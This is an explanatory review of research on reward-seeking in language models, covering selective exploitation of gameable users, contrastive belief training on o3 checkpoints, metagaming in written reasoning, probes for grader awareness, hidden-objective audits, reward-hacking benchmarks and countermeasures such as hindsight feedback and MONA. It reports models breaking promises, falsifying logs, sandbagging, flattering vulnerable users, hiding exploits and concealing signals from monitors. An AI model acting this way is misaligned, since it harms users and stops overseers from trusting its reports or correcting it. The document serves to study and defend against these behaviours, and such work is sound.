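Suppose two users bring a chatbot the same kind of problem, and only one of them would reward a harmful answer. A model that plays to its evaluators will treat them differently. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, made this comparison in three of the settings that Williams and colleagues had designed: therapy talk, action advice and political questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation, which meant encouraging the bad habit or, in the political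 setting, adopting the user's politics. If $H_G(t)$ is the average score with gameable users after $t$ steps of training, and $H_{NG}(t)$ the average with other users, then

$$\text{exploitation gap}(t) = H_G(t) - H_{NG}(t)$$

The gap between a model's average harm scores with gameable users and with other users detects selective harm but can miss harm that is spread evenly. A model that averages 6 with gameable users and 2 with the rest has a gap of 4, while a model that eagerly encourages everyone might average 6 with both groups and have a gap of zero.

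The researchers used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and a small Llama model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. In the therapy-talk setting, a note in the prompt described the user's character, for example as someone who follows advice without question. In the other two settings, the model had to infer the type of user from cues in the message, such as how keenly the writer wanted validation. Each model's result was the largest gap it reached during training.

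The table gives rank correlations between that gap and three other measures. For model size, for example, a value of +1 would mean that the larger a model is, the more selectively it exploits users. Higher scores on the sycophancy test mean a safer model.

| Setting | Model size | General capability | Score on a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
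| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy conversations and more in the other two settings. The political result is the least robust. Its correlation with model size fell to between 0.12 and 0.56 when the researchers left out one model at a time.

Therapy talk and action advice gave opposite results even though the tasks are nearly the same. To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting one feature at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Adding notes that described the user as vulnerable had an unclear effect. The researchers then drew both groups' messages from the same pool, so that writing style no longer distinguished the groups, and the correlations came close to those in therapy talk. Larger models seem to be better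 both at responding to an explicit warning and at noticing and exploiting an unstated cue. Models are rarely told that a real user is easily led, so the less reassuring settings are probably closer to ordinary use.

### Why ordinary safety tests did not predict the gap

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven existing safety measures predicted which models would exploit users. The measures covered sycophancy, unethical choices in text games, three kinds of social bias, calibration and resistance to jailbreaks. Most did not predict exploitation, but the sycophancy test predicted it well in the action-advice setting, where the exploit consists largely of noticing what the user wants to hear.

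One of the bias tests also had statistically significant correlations in two settings, but with opposite signs (−0.64 in therapy talk and +0.65 for political questions). About one of the 21 correlations should be significant by chance. A developer who used this test to choose a safe model would have been right in one setting and wrong in the other. Similarly, Williams and colleagues had found that their safety data improved a model's test scores without protecting its gameable users.

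Testing the models for exploitation before training did not help much to predict their later behavior either. The three largest Qwen models all started with a gap of about zero. The 4-billion-parameter model's gap stayed there for the first half of training, then rose steeply and ended above those of the two smallest models. The researchers also measured how unlikely harmful answers were compared with safe ones under each untrained model, but this did not predict the reversal between settings. They concluded that developers have to run the training to find out how a model will behave.

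### How on-policy learning preserved some safety

GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the current model writes. Safety training makes harmful answers rare, so GRPO has few of them to reward. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a safety buffer. To check that the buffer came from safety training rather than model size, they trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with no prior chat or safety training. In therapy talk, both developed gaps like those of the smallest chat models, while chat models as large as these two showed little or no exploitation.

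The buffer also depends on which answers the training method selects. Williams and colleagues also drew their answers from the current model, but trained only on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated of every 160 conversations. If 1% of conversations are harmful and gameable users give all of those top ratings, then on average 1.6 of the 10 best-rated conversations will be harmful, so selection raises the harmful share from 1% to 16%. GRPO instead compares five answers to the same prompt. If 1% of the model's answers are harmful, about 95% of these groups will contain no harmful answers.

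Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that off-policy training bypasses the buffer, since it can feed a model harmful answers that the model would never have written. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by running off-policy training. In Cundy and Gleave's work on lie detectors, however, the off-policy method produced the more honest models. These claims can both be true, because on-policy learning protects a model from bad examples in somebody else's data but also lets it discover, by trial and error, what its evaluator will miss.

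The models in these experiments could earn reward without doing harm. The exploitation score explained 65% of the variation in reward for political questions, 29% for action advice and 5% for therapy talk. In the two advice settings, asking the user questions also raised the reward, so a model could please a gameable user without encouraging anything. The figure for therapy talk may be low partly because the models gave few harmful answers there.

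The harm scores look sound. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of 150 answers agreed with the three researchers' rankings about as closely as those agreed with each other, though it rated the advice as less harmful than they did. The simulated users are less reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same users' satisfaction, its predictions were within one point of the Llama model's only 12% of the time.

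Any comparison of this kind also depends on testers knowing which trait to sort users by. One of Williams and colleagues' models had learned to treat users differently according to their favourite colour, so testers who sorted users by gullibility alone might have found no difference in its behaviour.

### Teaching two copies opposite things about the grader

A more direct approach is to tell a model what its grader rewards and see whether it acts accordingly. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. Seemingly stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

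Such prompts are unreliable because a capable model may recognise them as tests. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it would have passed the test through the very behaviour the test was meant to detect.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind that post, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which some fact about the grader was true. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, which the researchers used for the training. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model being trained has no behaviour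 to copy.

Instilling only one belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and begins to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. A model made a similar inference in early trials. Researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that EU law favored comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions.

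To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against a second party. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. Both then solve the same programming problems. Let $p_1$ be the share of the first copy's solutions that use comprehensions, and $p_2$ the share of the second copy's. The grader gap is

$$p_1 - p_2$$

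If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero could mean that neither party influences the model or that both influence it equally.

Percentage points are misleading when a feature is already very common. If the copies used it 97% and 90% of the time, the gap would be only 7 points, but there was little room for it to be larger. For most comparisons the researchers therefore subtract log-odds:

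$$\text{log-odds gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The first pair of rates gives $0.85 - (-0.41) = 1.25$ after rounding, and the second gives $3.48 - 2.20 = 1.28$. On this scale the two effects are about equally strong.

### How the gap grew while o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU regulation. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair in both directions.

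Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoint were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps between those pairs should have changed as well. The growth in the grader's favour was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. On two of the other main tests, it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

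Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to complete its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
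|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model could escape a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was also small early and large late.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% rate doesn't show that they taught it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, perhaps because it had been assuming that graders want finished work. The 9% rate is no more reassuring than the 87%, since both depend on what the model believes about its grader.

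### Checks on the method and objections to it

To check the method against known answers, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame that version's training rather than the method, pointing out that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that the user version had learned its role least well. This is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the result.

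A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in making the models. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

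Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model adopted reward hacking more thoroughly than the Kimi model. The documents never mentioned the models' particular way of cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that one method.

The o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training, which is partly meant to make a model put its developer's wishes first, so the results can't be taken to describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b is better evidence of how a released model behaves.

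It is also strange for a company's leadership to have strong views about quotation marks, so a model might sensibly give more weight to a code grader on such a question without being disposed to please graders in general. That could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint. It explains the gap's growth less well, because all four checkpoints learned from the same documents, and it hardly applies to broken promises.

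The test is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results, and the models often failed to recall what they had learned when a task was complicated. A gap near zero on a new model could mean either that the grader's preferences don't affect its behavior or that it didn't learn what was in the documents. The comparison also covers only the parties that the researchers chose, and something else, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might influence the model more than any of them.

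Højmark and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that their evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. They also assume that the added training changed only the beliefs they targeted, and they did not compare the models broadly before and after. More capable models may one day detect that someone has edited their beliefs, and the method could then fail as prompts do now.

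### Reading what a model writes about its grader

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes discuss the grader without any prompting. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the story. It covers any reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor the model, as long as the scoring or monitoring is not part of the scenario's story. The reasoning counts even if it is wrong, or if the model doesn't know whether it is in training, testing or real use.

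The method compares how often such reasoning appears at different stages of training. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment-test samples containing explicit suspicion of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the wider sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a setting where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. OpenAI has seen the same increase in more recent training runs.

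In one test, OpenAI told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. As training went on, the model mentioned being evaluated more often. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, this increase disappeared. The model seems to reason about being evaluated when it has something to gain from doing so.

Searching transcripts for obvious words would miss many of the model's references to its evaluators. As training went on, the model more often used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. It also mentioned "Redwood" more often than OpenAI, apparently as a loose label for anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Researchers found these terms only by reading large numbers of transcripts.

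What happened after safety training is harder to interpret. The table compares the late capabilities checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The result in the last row could be a success, or the model could have learned to stop mentioning the grader while still behaving as the grader wished. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which. The first row shows why the second possibility is a serious concern. Safety training left most of the metagaming on that task in place, presumably because a model that correctly guesses what training rewards already behaves that way, which leaves training nothing to correct.

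Metagaming is not harmful in itself and occurs alongside both good and bad behaviour. It is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These rates count only cases that the models put in writing and the filters flagged.

Comparing a model's written reasoning with its actions gives some idea of how often it plays to the grader without saying so. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

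### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can also look for awareness of a grader in a model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, a monitor of this activity found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 distinguished internally between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction became stronger during training. Anthropic used probes and a tool that translates internal activity into text, and found that awareness of the grader was concentrated in coding tasks with a high risk of exploitation. This awareness usually seemed to be a passive expectation of being graded, but in some cases the evidence suggested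 that the model was deliberately acting to satisfy the grader it assumed was there.

A probe can detect that a model knows its work will be graded, but it doesn't show what the model does with that knowledge. To find out, Anthropic suppressed the representation while the model worked. The reward fell, so the representation did influence behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks.

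These results are milder than those from o3, but the two experiments tested different things. Anthropic removed the thought of the grader from a finished model, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what unfinished models believed the grader wanted. A model could behave decently when it isn't thinking about graders and still break a promise if it learned that a grader would reward it for doing so.

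Methods that examine a model's internals also have limits. Anthropic tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into simpler features. Anthropic suggested that the idea of being graded may be too complex for the available features to capture. The text-translation tool can also produce false positives, which is one reason to check its results against probes.

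Penalising written reasoning or internal signs may teach a model to hide them, so OpenAI for now uses the reasoning to check whether other detection methods work. This is possible only while models still write such reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues cite an explicit example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

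### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In an audit, investigators try to discover whether anything is wrong with a finished model, whereas the tests so far start from a suspicion about what the model is responding to. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried such an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, using a model they had given a secret aim.

They first trained it on synthetic documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had learned a general disposition to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Højmark and colleagues describe this experiment as closely related to their own, because in both a belief learned only from documents changed the model's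 behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three identified the aim, using methods that included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour with unusual prompts and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not identify the aim.

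This tests the investigators harder than a benchmark would, because nobody told them which behaviour to count. But it probably overstates what an audit can do with an ordinary model, because the aim was artificial and the training data included documents that spelled out the flaws. If users' ratings had made a model manipulative, its training data would contain no such documents, only many thumbs-up ratings that each look harmless. Outside researchers who study commercial models are also usually in the same position as the team that failed.

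### Current reward-hacking scores

A reward-hacking benchmark gives a model tasks with a loophole and counts how often the model uses it. The safety company Gray Swan published results of this kind in December 2026 as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
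|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's results, and open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an earlier study in which researchers gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. In Gray Swan's results, however, the most capable models are among the most honest, so a developer's training choices now seem to matter more than the model's capability.

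The small differences at the top of the table mean less. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and one failure in 25 attempts would be 4%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% must average over repeated attempts or partial scores. If each scenario counts equally and all of the cheating came from one of them, the model would have cheated in 20% of its attempts at that scenario. A slight tendency to cheat in every scenario could produce the same average.

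Twenty-five scenarios also cannot cover everything people ask of an agent. If a model cheats on one in twenty kinds of task, 25 scenarios picked at random have about a 28% chance of including none of that kind.

Results can also differ sharply between tests. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. Højmark and colleagues recount that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. OpenAI may have largely solved the problem in the following months, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not give a model the same opportunities to cheat.

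Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they get stuck or find the easier routes blocked. If so, a benchmark of tasks that the best models can solve honestly would give them little reason to cheat.

A low score is also weak evidence of why a model didn't cheat. Reward hacking is a behaviour, while reward-seeking concerns what a model's behaviour depends on, and either can occur without the other. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit may have no notion of a grader, while one that thinks constantly about its grader could score close to zero because it believes that this grader punishes cheating.

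In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports Gray Swan's view, drawn from its scores, that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The evidence for this is mixed. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned fairly harmless cheating from examples and then cheated in more harmful ways. But another post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports no wider misalignment in models that discovered the cheats for themselves during reinforcement learning. It compares this result with a similar experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, which did find some misalignment, but inconsistently and at low rates, mostly in tests of whether a model would disrupt its monitoring or frame a colleague.

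## Countermeasures that change what is rewarded

If a model tailors its behaviour to please its evaluators, a developer can penalise the cases that a test catches, but the model still gains from the cases that the test misses. Other countermeasures change when the evaluator judges, which action the judgement applies to, or how far ahead a model can gain reward from its current actions. Some work with a flawed reward and try to change what the model learns from it. Most of the methods below need less information about the truth than Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement, but each depends on its own assumption.

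### Judging advice after its outcome

Ratings that people give before they know the outcome reflect what the advice led them to expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome first. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The assistant talks to a user, who then decides what to do.
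2. A simulator, which can be another language model, works out what follows from that decision.
3. An evaluator sees the conversation and its outcome, and compares them with those of another assistant.
4. The developer trains the policy on these comparisons as usual.

Let $s$ be a possible outcome and $U(s)$ its value to the user. After the conversation, the user gives each outcome a probability $b(s)$, while the simulator gives it a probability $P(s)$. The two kinds of feedback then reward different things:

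$$\text{immediate value} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing doesn't give the resolution. A set like this one has a 20% chance of having 8K. Buying a suitable set earns 1 point, buying an unsuitable one loses 1 point, and buying nothing earns 0. If the assistant says the set has 8K and the customer believes it, the purchase seems worth 1 point. In hindsight it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so it is better for the assistant to admit that the listing doesn't give the resolution.

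Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations. The chatbot could see the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the simulator. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

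| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. The harm was greater under PPO, the on-policy method.

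The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The first ratings were nearly the same for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). The second ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.71 for the hindsight chatbot. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases made with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% of those made with the hindsight chatbot. This is good evidence that training with hindsight can make chatbots deceive real people less, at least in a small imitation shop.

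The main difficulty is that the simulator has to predict the consequences that matter. Checking whether a television has 8K is much easier than predicting the consequences of advice about a marriage or a gambling habit. Another problem is that participants who bought nothing received no further information. If training works the same way, hindsight won't reveal when an assistant has talked customers out of good purchases, as the filtered booking assistant did with trips, unless the simulator also shows people what they missed.

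### When the model can influence the simulation

Hindsight removes the reward for a false claim only if the claim doesn't change the simulator's prediction. In the television example, suppose the assistant's claim raises the simulator's predicted chance of 8K from 20% to $p$. The lie then earns $2p - 1$, which is more than honesty earns if $p$ exceeds a half, so the assistant still has an incentive to lie. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

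The simulator can use the same model as the assistant without causing this problem. When Liang and colleagues tried this, true value under PPO was 0.12, only slightly lower than with the larger simulator. But keeping the conversation out of the prompt doesn't make the simulator's predictions correct. If the simulator always overrates one brand, training will reward an assistant for steering customers to that brand, even though the assistant didn't cause the error.

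The assistant can also influence the simulated customer, whose decision has to depend on the conversation for the advice to matter. Some of that influence is legitimate, but a simulation can reward illegitimate influence if its customer is easily led or if it checks only some of the consequences.

### Rewarding an action other than the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes decoupled approval, a method that separates an action's effect on the evaluator from the reward for that action. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks the evaluator about the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

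For example, suppose an agent can do its work, which the evaluator values at 1, or press a button, which the evaluator values at 0. The button adds 10 to any score the evaluator sends. Under ordinary feedback, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1. Under decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button half the time, every score rises by 5 on average. Working then scores 6 and pressing the button scores 5, so working keeps its true lead of 1 point. In general, if $\delta(k)$ is the evaluator's opinion of the action $k$ that the agent asks about, and $c$ is the distortion caused by the action it carries out,

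$$\mathbb{E}(\text{score} \mid k) = \delta(k) + \mathbb{E}(c)$$

The last term is the same for every $k$, so it doesn't favour any action.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which agents collected apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw.

| Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average score for apples |
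|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval here meant a judgement of an action's long-term value, and the agent maximised it one step at a time. Using approval this way brought most of the improvement by itself, and decoupling reduced tampering further. Agents that received approval for the action they took didn't go looking for the blocks, but tampered when they came across them on their way to the apples.

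A trained network supplied the approval. People could not have given this much feedback, because most of the agents took about 100 million steps. They would also have to judge actions the agent never carried out, without seeing the consequences.

In a chatbot, decoupling could mean showing a user one answer and asking for a rating of another. If the first answer put the user in a good mood, that would raise the rating of whichever answer came next, so no particular answer would gain an advantage. But the guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, which specifically raises its own scores. An answer that convinces a user of a falsehood could be one, because the user would then rate other answers higher if they repeat the falsehood.

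A more basic difficulty with text is that an evaluator has to read an answer to judge it, whereas they can judge a proposed movement in a game without the movement taking place. Decoupling can therefore protect against influence that carries over from one answer to the next, but not against flattery or false evidence that affects the rating of the answer containing it.

### Leaving some effects out of the reward

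Another way to cut a causal link is to calculate the reward as if a particular effect had not happened. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) have designers mark some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy for deliberate influence to do harm. A person's political beliefs might be one. If $Z_a$ is the state of the delicate part after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is its state after some default action, training maximises

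$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a)$$

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent's plans are scored as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. It will still take the short route if the person falls in for some other reason.

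The method could remove an assistant's reward for compliments. Suppose users approve of an answer 60% of the time, and a compliment raises this to 75% by improving their mood. If mood is treated as delicate, the reward is the approval users would have given in their original mood, which is 60% with or without the compliment. The assistant then has no incentive either to add the compliment or to leave it out.

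Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Marking users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still changed, because even random recommendations shifted them. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects on the delicate part are harmless.

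This would be hard to apply to a chatbot. Developers would need a causal model of the conversation and an estimate of how each user would have rated the answer in a different state of mind, a rating nobody can observe. They also can't mark every belief as delicate, and if the user's belief that a booking succeeded still affects the reward, the chatbot can earn reward by lying convincingly about the booking.

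### Shortening the model's planning

An assistant trained over a whole conversation can gain from a tactic that only pays off later, such as making the user dependent on it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove this incentive by giving each step credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's opinion of it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be, the two methods choose step $i$ to maximise different totals:

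$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + A_i$$

The overseer estimates how useful each step is without seeing what it leads to. Plans can still work over many steps, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

Suppose a model encourages a user to depend on it, which lowers the current rating by 0.1 and raises each of the next ten ratings by 0.05. Ordinary training gives this tactic a net reward of 0.4. Under MONA, the tactic loses 0.1 unless the overseer approves of it. A compliment that raises the current rating by 0.1 gains 0.1 under either method, so MONA doesn't discourage it.

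Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MONA, can't fix sycophancy within a single answer. They also prove that the model still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current step. MONA would therefore have changed little in InstructGPT's single-answer episodes, and is more relevant to long conversations and agents.

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

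In the other, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't use nationality and reached about the best score possible without it.

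A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty wasn't the main cause of the hidden signals. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. MONA's developers consider this drawback too great for current systems and recommend more monitoring instead. They are developing the method for systems whose plans people can no longer assess.

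### Hindsight or foresight

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see outcomes, while Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want to keep outcomes out of the overseer's approval. The second group tested including outcomes in the loan task by having a frozen model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model's decisions responded to it. They argue that hindsight feedback has the same weakness, and that developers should rely on foresight and deal with single-step manipulation by other means.

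The objection is stronger for some tasks than others. A shopping assistant can't change whether a television has 8K, so checking the outcome exposes its lie. In the loan task, the outcome depended on a decision that the summary could influence, and the score didn't penalise the use of nationality. Hindsight therefore seems best suited to advice whose consequences are easy to check, and foresight to tasks where a model can influence the process that produces the outcome. Neither group compared the two methods on the same task.

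### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions used in training but leaves the flawed training signal in place. For example, if some training examples contain code that passes the visible tests but fails on other inputs, the developer adds a request for that kind of code to the prompt, then removes the request when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to write such code when asked, rather than to cheat in general.

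Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that the technique reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without substantially reducing the abilities they wanted the model to learn. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

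A simple calculation suggests why. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the model would write the bad code 1% of the time, the loss is about 4.6, and training has to change the model a lot. If the added request raises the probability to 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and there is little left to learn.

The method takes almost no extra work, but it can make the bad behaviour depend on context instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that this prompt reduced misalignment on standard tests. The model still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a harmless one.

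That is a particular concern for manipulation. A developer training on users' ratings might tell the model that flattery is welcome, then remove the instruction before release. But requests from users who want support and say they don't want a lecture may closely resemble that instruction, and some of these users will be the gameable ones the developer wanted to protect.

### Training for beneficial traits

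OpenAI has tried adding a reward for good behaviour in a wide range of situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run.

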